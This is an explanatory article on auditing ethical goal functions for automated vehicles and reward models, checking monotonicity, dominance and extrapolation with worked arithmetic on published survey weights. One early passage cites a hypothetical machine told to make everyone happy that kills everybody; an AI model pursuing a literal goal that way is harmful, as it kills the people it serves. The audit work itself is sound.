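# Checking monotonicity, dominance and extrapolation in parametric and learned ethical goal functions

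## Ethical goal functions and the three checks

An ethical goal function is a mathematical function that assigns a moral score to each possible outcome of a machine's action. The machine predicts the outcomes of each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the highest score, or the highest average score when outcomes are uncertain. Most of the work so far concerns automated vehicles. Suppose a car's brakes fail near a crossing, and every remaining path either injures someone or damages something. The goal function scores outcomes such as "a broken leg, no damage to the street" and "nobody hurt, a toppled light pole", and the car takes the path with the higher score.

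An ethical goal function can be a formula with a handful of weights that researchers estimate from people's choices, or a neural network, a far more flexible function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which they train on the same sort of choices. Both kinds can fail in ways that ordinary use would rarely reveal. A monotonicity check tests whether more harm ever raises the score. A dominance check tests whether an option that is worse in every respect can score higher than the better one. An extrapolation check tests whether a case is unlike anything in the data, because the function will return a score for it anyway.

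### Where the idea comes from

The term "ethical goal function" originated in the Netherlands. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, credit it to an earlier paper of their own and to a 2018 conference paper by Peter Werkhoven, Leon Kester and Mark Neerincx, *Telling autonomous systems what to do*. Kester works at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and Aliman was then at Utrecht University; much of the later work comes from the same two places. Aliman and Kester were worried about "perverse instantiation", where a machine reaches its literal goal in a way its makers would find appalling. In one of their examples, a machine given the goal of making all people happy kills everybody, because then no unhappy person remains.

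Their answer was a framework that they named augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism scores only the state of the world that an action leaves behind. The augmented version scores the whole step, from the starting state through the action to the result, as a particular person or society judges it. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, write this as U(s, a, s′), with a subscript for the person judging. So the score can take in whether the car broke the law, or who caused the danger, alongside the injuries. ("Outcome" has this wide sense from here on.)

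In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) call the framework descriptive because it records what a society wants its machines to do, not what is right. Since the society could be wrong or change its mind, they want the function to be open to revision at any time.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue for writing a car's values down rather than having the car learn them from examples of driving. They point out that collisions are rare, so no training set can cover every kind. A car that has only seen examples also has no principle to apply to a new situation, and can't justify its actions afterwards. Reed and colleagues want government bodies to define the functions, with input from citizens. Gros (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, adds that putting the ethical goals in a separate function lets developers answer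 for the driving and regulators for the ethics.

Gros also claims that explicit values will guide a vehicle properly in situations outside its training set. This is a claim about extrapolation, and writing the values as a formula does not make it true. Aliman and Kester concede that nobody can ask people to score every possible future scenario, so any ethical goal function is an approximation based on the cases people did judge. Someone still has to check how it behaves in the other cases.

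### From choices to a score

The first job is to decide which features of an outcome count. Each such feature is an attribute (physical harm, say) and the values it can take are its levels (no harm, minor injury, severe injury, death). Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, had 100 people rate how relevant a starting list of attributes was to various traffic scenarios. The participants also proposed additions, and two of them, environmental harm and energy efficiency, made it into the results. The simplest goal function on such a list is a weighted sum:

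U(x) = w₁·u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂·u₂(A₂(x)) + …

Here A₁(x) is the level of the first attribute in outcome x, u₁ turns that level into a number, and w₁ is the attribute's weight. This model is parametric because the analyst fixes the formula in advance and estimates only a few weights.

People are bad at stating how much weight they give each attribute of an option, so researchers infer the weights from a choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options described by their attributes. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025) describes the procedure. The analyst picks the attributes, their levels and the form of the utility function, collects the choices, and finds the weights that fit them best. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026),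 a Utrecht dissertation, places this estimation at the end of a series of studies on which attributes people care about.

Fitting needs a bridge from scores to choices, because people don't answer like calculators. Two people may answer the same question differently, and so may one person on two days. The usual bridge is random utility theory. A chooser's utility for an option is the score U plus a random term for everything the analyst can't see, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow one particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option i out of a set comes out as

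P(i) = exp U(xᵢ) / [exp U(x₁) + exp U(x₂) + … + exp U(xₙ)]

With a weighted sum for U, this is the multinomial logit model. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every U leaves every P unchanged. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable by maximizing the sum of log P over those choices.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the whole process. It has two attributes, injury and property damage, each with levels 0 to 3, and uses the level itself as the numeric value. A hundred people answer each of two questions.

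| | Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | injury 1, damage 0 | injury 0, damage 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Question 2 | injury 1, damage 0 | injury 0, damage 1 | 25 | 75 |

With two questions and two weights, the model can match both shares exactly, which maximizes the likelihood. For two options, the formula sets the difference in scores equal to the logarithm of the odds. So the injury weight minus twice the damage weight must equal ln(40/60), or −0.41, and the injury weight minus the damage weight must equal ln(25/75), or −1.10. Solving gives −0.69 for damage and −1.79 for injury. Both are negative, as one would hope. The trade-off ratio is the injury weight divided by the damage weight, about 2.6, so under this function avoiding one level of injury justifies up to 2.6 levels of property damage.

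The logit formula describes people, who split 60 to 40 on question 1, but a machine that maximises the score takes option B every time. It would do so even if people had split 51 to 49, so a small error that reverses the order of two scores can determine what the machine does in every such case.

### Networks and reward models

A weighted sum makes a strong assumption about moral judgement. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and warn that conventional models of this form can mislead, because people facing moral choices often go by rules of thumb, emotions or duties. Choice modellers call this misspecification, a mismatch between the formula and the preferences it is meant to describe. For example, the toy function penalises the step from level 2 to level 3 injury exactly as much as the step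 from 0 to 1, which hardly anyone would agree with if level 3 is death.

Machine learning is one way to avoid this problem, and Smeele and colleagues report that it usually predicts choices better. In its simplest form, a neural choice model keeps the logit formula but replaces the weighted sum with a network that takes in the attribute levels and outputs a score. Training is still a search for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable (in machine learning, the same quantity with its sign flipped is called cross-entropy loss). A goal function whose shape comes from this kind of training is a learned model. It can fit curved relationships in the data, but it has no single injury weight whose sign one could look up, and the trade-off ratio becomes a ratio of two slopes that may differ from one outcome to the next.

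The reward models behind today's chatbots are a special case. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. A network gives each answer a score r, and the training assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

which is the logit formula with two options. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. So a reward model is a learned choice model, and where the scored qualities are moral ones it serves as an ethical goal function as well. What it lacks is a list of attributes. Its input is text, and an auditor who wants to raise one harm and hold everything else fixed has to rewrite the text with some care.

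### The three checks

Aliman and Kester, in their paper on requisite variety, suggest examining a goal function as a security engineer would. An attacker who knows ordinary moral intuitions can look for outcomes that the function ranks in the wrong order, without having to fool the car's cameras. The three checks are a more systematic way to find such outcomes, and they mostly cover errors that people can recognise without settling a moral dispute. For example, a function that rates an outcome as better because a second leg is broken is wrong, even though people disagree about how many toppled light poles are as bad as one broken leg.

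For the definitions, write an outcome as a list of levels x = (x₁, x₂, …), and let a higher number always mean more harm. (A benefit goes in with its scale reversed. Some attributes, such as a victim's age, have no direction that everyone accepts, and somebody must choose one before the checks can apply.)

A goal function is monotonic if raising a harm, with all else fixed, never raises the score. Formally, if y has a higher level than x on one attribute and the same levels on all the others, then U(y) ≤ U(x). For a smooth function, this means that the slope in each harm must be zero or negative everywhere, which is a demanding requirement. The auditor checks whether any outcome scores higher after one of its harms gets worse and nothing else changes.

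One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When lower values are better, x dominates y if xₖ ≤ yₖ for every attribute k and xₖ < yₖ for at least one. The auditor checks whether any dominated option scores higher than an option that dominates it.

For a function that depends only on the attribute levels, the monotonicity and dominance checks are equivalent. If x dominates y, we can get from x to y by worsening one attribute at a time, and if no single step raises the score, y can't score higher than x. The checks are no longer equivalent when something besides the levels affects the decision, such as a bonus for the first option in the list or a rule that applies before the sum, or when the options are gambles over several outcomes.

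Attribute priority goes further than dominance by requiring that one attribute outweigh another, such as injury over property damage. The toy function is monotone in both attributes but fails a strict version of this requirement. Injury 1 with no damage scores −1.79, while damage 3 with no injury scores −2.08, so the machine would slightly injure someone to avoid the property damage. Whether that is a fault depends on what the society wants, so a moral decision has to come before this check.

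To extrapolate is to compute U(x) for an outcome x outside the data support S, the region of attribute combinations that the survey or training data cover. The loosest way to define S takes the range of each attribute separately, and a stricter one takes only mixtures of the combinations that people saw. The toy survey covers injury levels 0 and 1 and damage levels 0 to 2, but no option in it combined an injury with damage. So "injury 1, damage 2" lies inside both ranges but outside the stricter support. The auditor asks which of the outcomes that the machine may meet lie outside S, and what justifies their scores other than the form of the formula.

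The extrapolation check has no simple pass mark. For monotonicity and dominance, a single counterexample shows that the function fails, but finding none shows that it passes only if the search was exhaustive. Without an exhaustive search, a guarantee requires a hard constraint, which is a property ensured by the model's form or a proof. For example, a negative weight guarantees monotonicity in a plain weighted sum. A soft constraint is a property that training encourages, for instance by penalizing each violation found, but does not guarantee for cases that weren't checked.

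### Why accuracy is no substitute

Researchers usually report a choice model's predictive accuracy, which is the share of choices (ideally ones not used for fitting) in which the model gives the highest score to the option people took. Accuracy is useful for other purposes, but it doesn't show whether the model passes any of the three checks.

In the toy survey, the fitted function puts option B first in both questions, so it predicts 135 of the 200 answers, or 67.5%. No function of the attributes can do better, because the other 65 answers went against the majority on identical questions. A rival function with a weight of −1 for injury and +0.2 for damage also puts B first both times and matches this accuracy, even though it rates an option higher for causing more property damage.

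The likelihood does distinguish these two functions, because it depends on the size of the predicted shares as well as their order (the log-likelihood is about −123.5 for the fitted function and −134.4 for the rival). But it can't distinguish the fitted function from a third one that is identical except for a bonus of 5 points whenever damage reaches level 3. No question contained level 3, so the third function has exactly the same accuracy and likelihood as the fitted one. With the third function, the machine would rank total destruction of the street above no damage.

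Real surveys are larger, and their gaps are less regular. If only 1% of the test questions include an option with a death, a model can get all of them wrong and lose just one percentage point of accuracy. Surveys also rarely include dominated options, because analysts learn little about weights from a question with an obvious answer. Some surveys do include one, as Gros and colleagues did, but they used it to catch inattentive participants, not to test the goal function. Their goal function predicts 63.8% of choices on average, and its formula for life-threatening situations gives a minor traffic offence a larger penalty than a moderate one.

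## Reading signs and level order from a parametric goal function

A parametric goal function is the easiest kind to check, because its behaviour depends only on a short table of weights. The function that penalises a minor traffic offence more than a moderate one has 48 estimated parameters, split over two models. Gros and colleagues present it as the first ethical framework for automated vehicles to be quantified with data from real participants, but they call it a first step and not a complete ethical engine for cars.

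### A goal function from 89 participants

For this study, the researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus. About four in five were students, and about as many were between 18 and 24. Two failed the attention checks, and the other 87 each answered 24 questions drawn at random from a pool of 30. Each question offered two actions the car could take and a third option of taking no action. People chose the third option only 3.4% of the time.

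Six attributes, each with four levels, described the actions. Physical harm ranges from none to death, psychological damage from none to lasting trauma, and environmental harm from minimal to large-scale destruction. Legality concerns the car's own driving. A minor infraction is briefly crossing into a bus-only lane, a moderate one is speeding by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area, and a severe one is an offense such as running a red light. The other two attributes describe the victim. Moral responsibility ranges from a person who ran onto the road without looking to one who was pushed. "Fair innings" is the idea that someone who has already lived a long life has a weaker claim to more years, and its levels range from people over 80 to children.

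Gros and colleagues call a scenario critical if both actions cause a severe injury or a death, and non-critical if both cause a minor injury or none. They never paired an outcome of one kind with one of the other, because they expected that people would then always avoid the worse injury and ignore everything else. In critical scenarios they used only the two highest levels of psychological damage, since people in a pilot study found it odd that someone could die without distress to anyone.

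The finished function works in two stages. If one option falls in the lower harm group and the other in the higher group, the car takes the one in the lower group, whatever the other attributes are. If both fall in the same group, the car adds up the weights for each option and takes the one with the higher score. It uses one logit model for critical scenarios and another for non-critical ones.

Choice modellers call such a design semi-compensatory. In a weighted sum, a good level on one attribute can compensate for a bad level on another, and a rule that comes first rules this out. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, illustrate it with imaginary commuters. The weather, the hills and the travel time settle whether they consider cycling at all, and only then do they compare it with public transport. For a monotonicity check the rule is good news.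 An option with a severe injury can never beat one with a minor injury, so the auditor only needs to look at steps within each group. (The main survey never tested the rule, since no question mixed the groups. It rests on what people did in the pilot.)

Gros and colleagues fitted the critical model to 837 choices and the non-critical model to 1,251. They report a rho-squared of 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical model, and describe this as a strong fit. Rho-squared measures how far the log-likelihood improves on a model that gives all three options equal chances. Much of that improvement is easy to achieve, because a model that captured only the fact that people almost never choose "no action" would already reach about 0.26.

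The 63.8% accuracy comes from cross-validation, in which Gros and colleagues fit the model on four fifths of the choices and predicted the remaining fifth, five times over. The five results range from 57.5% to 66.6%, and guessing randomly between the two actions would get 50%. Some of the shortfall is due to disagreement between participants, whose agreement they measured at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

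### Reading the critical table level by level

These are the weights that Gros and colleagues printed for critical scenarios, with the levels in their order.

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | not used | not used | severe injury +0.45 | death −0.70 |
| Psychological damage | not used | not used | moderate distress −0.99 | severe trauma −1.54 |
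| Victim's responsibility | full 0 | partial −1.40 | none −1.89 | pushed −1.47 |
| Victim's age | over 80: 0 | 50–70: −0.33 | 20–49: −1.77 | child: −1.30 |
| Legality | legal 0 | minor infraction −1.71 | moderate infraction −1.24 | severe violation −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | minimal 0 | low +0.49 | moderate −0.41 | high −0.60 |

The audit that follows is new arithmetic on these printed weights, not something that Gros and colleagues report.

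Every critical action causes either a severe injury or a death, so only the gap between their weights can affect which action the car takes. That gap is 1.15 and correctly favors severe injury over death. The positive weight on severe injury (+0.45) therefore doesn't reward hurting people.

For a level-coded attribute (one with a separate weight for each level), the sign of a single weight does not show whether the levels are in the right order. The check has to compare neighbouring levels, and each level must score no higher than the next less harmful one. The sign of one weight is enough only in a plain weighted sum like the toy function.

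The critical table has 14 steps between adjacent levels, and the score rises on four of them. It rises by 0.47 from a minor to a moderate infraction, so if two manoeuvres are otherwise identical but one crosses a bus lane and the other speeds through a residential street, the car will choose the one that speeds. The score also rises by 0.49 from minimal to low environmental damage, so between two otherwise identical manoeuvres, the car will choose one that scratches the road slightly over one that leaves it undamaged.

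The other two rises are harder to call errors. The function penalises harm to a child (−1.30) less than harm to an adult between 20 and 49 (−1.77), but not everyone accepts that age should count at all. Gros and colleagues read these weights as a bias towards preserving younger lives, and on that reading the top two levels are in the wrong order. The score also rises by 0.42 from a victim with no responsibility, who was on a crosswalk, to a victim who was pushed, and it's not clear which of the two is more innocent.

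In the non-critical table, the score rises slightly on only two of 16 steps. The penalty for harm to a person over 80 is 0.19 larger than for harm to someone between 50 and 70, and the penalty for minimal environmental damage is 0.02 larger than for low damage. The three infractions are in the expected order (−0.58, −0.65, −0.99), and harm to a child has the largest penalty of the four age groups.

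Several of these reversals can favor the same action, and the critical function then ranks it above an action that is better in several respects.

### Testing whether a reversal is noise

With 87 participants, some levels will come out in the wrong order by chance. If the true values of two neighbouring levels are close, their estimated order will be wrong nearly half the time.

The printed table doesn't settle whether this has happened. For each weight it gives a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if one repeated the survey with other people, and a t-value, which is the weight divided by its standard error. The t-value for a minor infraction is −4.56, so the penalty is clearly different from the baseline of zero. But both infractions can be clearly different from zero without being clearly different from each other. Testing the reversal requires the standard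 error of the difference:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two weights, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and r is the correlation between their errors. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as more than noise.

The standard errors are 0.38 for the minor infraction and 0.32 for the moderate one. If the errors are uncorrelated, the denominator of z is 0.50 and z is about 0.95, which is well within the range of noise. If their correlation is 0.9, the denominator is 0.17 and z is about 2.8. The difference between the two levels exceeds the range of noise once the correlation is above about 0.78.

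Estimates for levels of the same attribute are normally highly correlated, because they are all measured from the same baseline and an error in the baseline estimate moves them together. Gros and colleagues report that the errors for the three kinds of infraction are positively correlated, at 0.93 for moderate and severe ones. If the correlation for minor and moderate infractions is close to that, this reversal is hard to explain by chance. These correlations describe how the estimation errors move together and depend heavily on which questions the survey asked, so they do not by themselves show that participants group legal breaches together in their minds, as Gros and colleagues suggest.

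Gros and colleagues do give the correlation for the two ages, 0.82. The standard errors are large, 0.63 and 0.66, and the difference between the ages has a z of only 1.2. The rise for low environmental damage has a z of 1.1 against the baseline. Both the difference and the rise could easily be noise.

All of these figures need some caution. The table gives standard errors even for the baselines (0.41 for fully legal driving), but a baseline fixed at zero shouldn't have one. The pool also contained only 12 critical questions. Choices between two actions in those questions yield 12 percentages, too few to determine 14 steps, so part of the table must depend on the few people who chose no action.

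A larger survey would reduce the noise. For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues collected 12,815 moral decisions from a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden, about six times as many decisions as Gros and colleagues. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so six times the data would make them about two and a half times smaller, but it wouldn't help separate steps that can't be distinguished with the questions asked.

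A wrong weight has the same effect on the car whether it arose by accident or because people really feel that way. A high z would be evidence about the participants, but the function fails the monotonicity check whether z is high or low.

### What happens to a level that disappears

Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of parameter estimates with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value in the critical model, and 30 such pairs in the non-critical model. So they "dropped or merged" some levels, which left about 14 parameters in each model, and they report that all remaining weights then had the expected signs. The 63.8% accuracy is for these reduced models.

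The removed levels include moderate infraction and low environmental damage, so two of the four reversals no longer appear in the critical table. They may still be in the function, depending on what "dropped or merged" means for each level, because the function must still score speeding through a residential street when a car is about to do it.

If the researchers merged the moderate infraction with the minor one, both would get the same penalty and the function would pass the check, though only with a tie. Merging it with severe violations would also pass, as long as the merged penalty is at least as large as the penalty for a minor infraction. But if they dropped the moderate infraction from the formula, it would add nothing to the sum and so get the same score as the baseline, which is fully legal driving. The function would then penalize crossing a bus lane but not speeding. With the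 original weights, this would increase the reversal from 0.47 to 1.71.

The statement "All remaining parameters have the expected sign" is true in each of these cases. The dropped level has no parameter, so it has no sign to check. Two negative weights can both have the expected sign and still be in the wrong order, as the child and adult weights are in the original table. Gros and colleagues don't print the reduced weights, so readers can't tell which case applies. An audit should therefore start from the full list of levels the machine can meet and check the score of each, rather than start from the list of parameters.

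Low environmental damage is less of a worry. If it falls back to the baseline, it ties with minimal damage, which is acceptable.

### Reading a trade-off

A table can have every level in the right order and still contain trade-offs that hardly anyone would accept. To find them, the auditor totals the values for whole outcomes.

Suppose two actions differ only in physical harm and legality. In one, the car drives legally and a person dies, which scores −0.70 + 0 = −0.70. In the other, the car briefly crosses into a bus lane and the person is severely injured but survives, which scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26. The first score is higher, so the car stays in its lane and kills the person. The first-stage rule doesn't change this choice, because severe injury and death belong to the same harm group.

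The trade-off ratio is 1.71 for a minor infraction and 1.15 for the step from severe injury to death, so the infraction weighs about one and a half times as much. Moderate and severe violations also have ratios above 1.15. Under these weights, the car will never break a traffic law to turn a death into a severe injury if the two actions are otherwise the same.

The participants probably didn't want this. When Gros and colleagues asked which attributes should always count, every participant named physical harm and 13% named legality, while 21% said legality should never count. The gap between the two scores is also uncertain, with a z of about 1.4 if the legality and injury estimates are uncorrelated. In the dissertation that includes this study, Gros presents it as demonstrating that such a function could go into real-time vehicle systems, where a gap of 0.56 would be enough to decide what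 the system does.

Other exchanges are less clear-cut. The same table rates the death of a person over 80 (−0.70) as less bad than a severe injury to a 30-year-old (0.45 − 1.77 = −1.32). Some people will find this appalling, but a few participants described similar reasoning, such as accepting the death of someone over 80 to spare a child a lifetime of post-traumatic stress. An auditor can list such exchanges but can't determine by arithmetic whether they are acceptable.

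By contrast, the function in *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) passes the sign check. It is for an imagined AI system that makes transport policy, and the data come from 99 Dutch car commuters who each judged 16 road schemes that raised or lowered a vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. The model sorts people into three groups, each with its own weights on these four outcomes, and all 12 weights are negative. The system then averages the groups' scores in proportion to group size. Since no group's score rises when any of the four outcomes increases, the average can't rise either.

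The design made this easier because each attribute had only two levels, so no middle level could be out of order, and the 16 schemes covered every combination. Still, in the smallest group (14% of people), the weight on a 300-euro tax rise is −2.56, compared with −0.56 for five extra deaths a year and −0.21 for a hundred extra serious injuries. For this group, the tax rise outweighs the extra deaths and injuries combined. The injury weight has a standard error of 0.29, so a second survey could well have produced a positive weight.

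### Curves and interactions

The weights in a plain sum can be read one by one. This stops working once the formula bends.

Suppose x is the number of people injured, and the analyst adds a squared term because participants seem to care less about the tenth injury than about the first:

U(x) = −2x + 0.15x²

The sign of the linear weight, −2, is not enough to show that more injuries always lower the score. The slope is −2 + 0.3x, which reaches zero at x = 6.7 and is positive above that. Four injuries score −5.6 and ten score −5.0, so the machine would choose to injure ten people rather than four.

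For a formula of the form −ax + bx² with a and b positive, the turning point is at a/(2b). It should lie beyond the largest x the machine can encounter, not just the largest in the survey. The turning point is also an estimate. If a is 2 and b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20, it lies somewhere between 5 and 10 injuries. An analyst who wants concern to flatten without reversing can use a curve such as −log(1 + x), which keeps falling as x grows.

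Interactions cause a similar problem. An interaction is a term that multiplies two attributes, so that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Gros and colleagues left them out but mention them as a next step, and their participants gave a reason to include them: several said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child. Here is an invented example, with injury and the victim's blame both on a scale from 0 to 3:

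U = −1.0·injury + 0.4·injury·blame

The interaction term 0.4·blame·injury is meant to make an injury count for less if the victim caused the danger. With this term, the slope in injury is −1.0 + 0.4·blame. The slope is −1.0 for a blameless victim, as intended, but +0.2 for a victim with the highest blame level, 3. The function therefore gives a higher score to a worse injury when the victim is a pedestrian who ran onto the road and has that level of blame.

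The printed weight of −1.0 is the slope only where blame is zero. If the analyst had measured blame from the middle of its scale, the same function would have a weight of −0.4, so the size of the weight depends on how blame is coded.

The check is still finite. If a formula contains products of different attributes but no squares, its slope in one attribute changes linearly with each of the others. The largest slope therefore occurs at a corner, where every other attribute is at one end of its range. With six attributes, each slope has 32 corners to check, or 192 in total. If the attributes have discrete levels, one can skip the algebra and compare every pair of outcomes that differ by one level in one attribute. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 outcomes and 18,432 such pairs, which an ordinary computer can check in a moment.

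### Weights that vary from person to person

A single set of weights describes an average participant. Gros and colleagues suggest a mixed logit model as a later refinement. Each weight then has a distribution across the population, and the analyst estimates its mean and spread. This distribution is usually normal, which means it extends to infinity in both directions. The fitted model therefore gives some share of people a weight with the wrong sign, whatever the data are.

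The share of people with a wrong sign can be large. Suppose the weight on injury is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Zero is then 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and 10.6% of the modelled population prefers more injury to less. With six independent attributes like this one, 49% of people have at least one wrong sign. Reducing the share for a single attribute to 1% would require a standard deviation of 0.43 or less.

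This fault doesn't arise if the machine uses only the mean weights, but if it draws simulated citizens from the distribution and lets them vote, about one in ten of them will vote for more injury. Their trade-off ratios are also unreliable, because some of them have a weight near zero, and dividing by it gives very large positive or negative numbers.

Transport researchers met this problem two decades ago, when models of travel choice implied that some people would pay for a longer journey. Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using Mixed Logit models*, argue that attributes missing from the data can produce this result. For example, someone who works on the train may choose a slower one for that reason. If the data don't record this, the model attributes the benefit of working to the extra travel time. Hess and colleagues warn against interpreting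 such an estimate as a pure effect of travel time.

The same mistake can happen in moral surveys. A participant who reads about a car swerving into a bus lane might picture a bus full of passengers. None of the six attributes covers that danger, so the weight for a minor infraction would include the penalty for it.

### Forcing the sign

An analyst who is certain about a direction can build it into the estimation by replacing the weight with

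β = −exp(θ)

The software then searches for the best θ, which may be any number, and β is negative whatever θ turns out to be. For an attribute with several levels, the analyst does the same for each step:

β(minor) = −exp(θ₁)

β(moderate) = β(minor) − exp(θ₂)

β(severe) = β(moderate) − exp(θ₃)

Every level now scores below the one before it, which makes this a hard constraint.

When the unconstrained fit has a reversal, the constrained search shrinks the reversed step towards zero. For the traffic offences, θ₂ would go towards minus infinity, and minor and moderate infractions would have almost the same penalty (about −1.4, if their errors are uncorrelated and nothing else changes). The car would no longer prefer speeding to using the bus lane, but it would be almost indifferent between them. The standard error of θ₂ becomes meaningless, because lowering θ₂ further barely affects the fit.

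The same trick works for random weights. If θ is normally distributed across the population, −exp(θ) follows a lognormal distribution with its sign reversed, so it is negative for everyone. The distribution's long tail implies that a few people have extremely strong views, and analysts often prefer other shapes. Hensher (2005), in *The signs of the times*, therefore shows how to impose a single sign across the entire range of each of several other distributions, using car commuters' choices among routes with different times and costs. He argues that a change of sign often makes little sense for journeys that people have to make, but also notes growing evidence that some travel time can be a benefit.

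That second remark is the main objection to forcing a sign. A wrong sign is often the only visible symptom that something is missing from the survey, that participants misread a level, or that people really do hold the preference the analyst considers impossible. The constraint turns that symptom into a harmless-looking weight close to zero. Perhaps participants penalised harm to adults of 20 to 49 so heavily because they pictured parents with small children at home. Family status appears in the longer list of attributes that Gros and colleagues started from, but not in the survey itself. With a constraint on age, nobody would have had a reason to ask. (In this case a real preference seems unlikely, since the non-critical model puts both the ages and the infractions in the expected order.)

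The objection is stronger when the aim is to describe people than when it is to control a car. A society might decide that its cars must never choose the worse of two traffic offences, regardless of survey results. But that is a moral decision, and somebody should make it openly instead of leaving it to the estimation code.

The analyst can fit the model with and without the constraint, publish both tables, and compare the log-likelihoods. For a single reversed step, the constraint lowers the log-likelihood by roughly z²/2. For the two infractions, the loss would be negligible, about 0.4, if their errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 4, a clear sign that the constraint is overriding something in the answers. The two fits give the loss directly, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation. Gros and colleagues have put their data in an online repository,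 so anyone could run this comparison.

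## Dominance between options, lotteries and attributes

The critical table has two steps that clearly run the wrong way, from a minor to a moderate infraction and from minimal to low environmental damage. When both steps favor the same action, the function scores that action higher even though it is worse on both attributes. A function with every step in the right order can't do this, as long as it scores all options in the same way.

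### The proof, and a pair of actions that fails the check

If x dominates y, worsening one attribute at a time leads from x to y. Call the outcomes along the way z₀ = x, z₁, z₂ and so on, up to z_K = y after K steps. Monotonicity then gives

U(x) = U(z₀) ≥ U(z₁) ≥ … ≥ U(z_K) = U(y)

The dominated option can score as high as the better one but never higher. If every increase in harm strictly lowers the score, the dominated option must score lower.

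The chain may pass through outcomes that never occur. Changing one attribute at a time from "minor injury, low distress" to "death, severe trauma" requires passing through either a death with low distress or a minor injury with severe trauma. An auditor who skips such combinations as unrealistic can find every remaining step correctly ordered and still miss a reversal between the two ends, so they have to compare the dominated pairs directly.

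The table of critical weights contains such pairs, for example two actions that do the same harm to the same person and differ only in legality and environmental damage.

| | Legality | Environmental damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action P | minor infraction, −1.71 | minimal, 0 | −1.71 |
| Action Q | moderate infraction, −1.24 | low, +0.49 | −0.75 |

Q is worse on both counts, yet it scores 0.96 higher. The logit formula predicts that 72% of people would choose Q over P, and a car that maximises the score would always choose Q.

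The 16 combinations of legality and environmental damage form 84 pairs in which one combination dominates the other. The function puts 12 of these pairs in the wrong order, even though only two of the six steps in these two rows of the table are wrong. A wrong step can also outweigh a harm that the function orders correctly. If Q left the victim with severe trauma and P with only moderate distress, Q would lose 0.55 but still score 0.41 higher than P.

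With a third reversal, the car can even choose a death. Suppose one action severely injures a 30-year-old, with a minor infraction and minimal damage, for a total of −3.03. Another kills a child, with a moderate infraction and low damage, for a total of −2.75. If harm to a child counts as worse than harm to an adult, as Gros and colleagues read their own results, the second action is worse in four respects and the function prefers it. (All these totals use the full table, before the researchers dropped or merged levels.)

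### Constants and rival options

If the options don't share one function, a dominated option can win even when every step between attribute levels has the right sign. The model that Gros and colleagues fitted to critical scenarios also has a constant for each position in the question, 2.44 for option A and 2.15 for option B. The difference of 0.29 favors A whatever the options contain. Suppose A causes high environmental damage, B causes moderate damage, and they are otherwise the same. A's attributes score 0.19 less than B's, but the constants make A score 0.10 higher overall.

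Gros and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constants, and they do little harm in a survey. In a car, however, "option A" would only mean whichever manoeuvre the software lists first, so anyone who installs such a function should remove the constants or make them equal.

A constant can carry meaning when it belongs to a labelled option. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, distinguish unlabelled surveys, which offer route A or route B, from labelled ones, which offer a car or a train. Each label can have its own constant and even its own weights. In a moral survey the labels might be "swerve" and "stay in lane", and a negative constant for swerving could express the view that steering into someone is worse than failing to avoid someone. An option that is better on every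 listed attribute might then rightly lose, because the list omits this difference. It is clearer to add "the car redirected the danger" as an attribute and score every option with the same function.

A fully connected network causes a less visible problem. If an analyst feeds the attributes of both options into one network that outputs two scores, each score can depend on the rival's attributes. Here is an invented case with a single harm h:

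V(A) = −h(A) − 1.5·h(B)

V(B) = −h(B) − 1.5·h(A)

The formula treats both options alike, and each option's score falls when its own harm rises, so checking each score against only that option's harm reveals no problem. But V(A) − V(B) equals 0.5·[h(A) − h(B)], so the more harmful option always scores higher. If A harms nobody and B has harm level 3, A scores −4.5 and B scores −3.

For such models, the auditor has to check the difference in scores, D(x, y) = V(A) − V(B), where x is the outcome of A and y the outcome of B. Two conditions guarantee that a dominated option never scores higher than the option that dominates it. First, making A worse must never raise D, and making B worse must never lower it. Second, D must be zero when the outcomes are identical. Then, if x dominates y, D(x, y) ≥ D(y, y) = 0. The network above violates the first condition, and the unequal constants violate the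 second.

### Choosing at random from the scores

All of this assumes that the machine takes the option with the highest score. A machine that instead samples its action from the logit probabilities will sometimes take a dominated option, even if its goal function is monotone. When the two options' scores differ by 1, it takes the dominated one 1/(1 + e) of the time, or about 27%. When they differ by 3, it still does so about 5% of the time.

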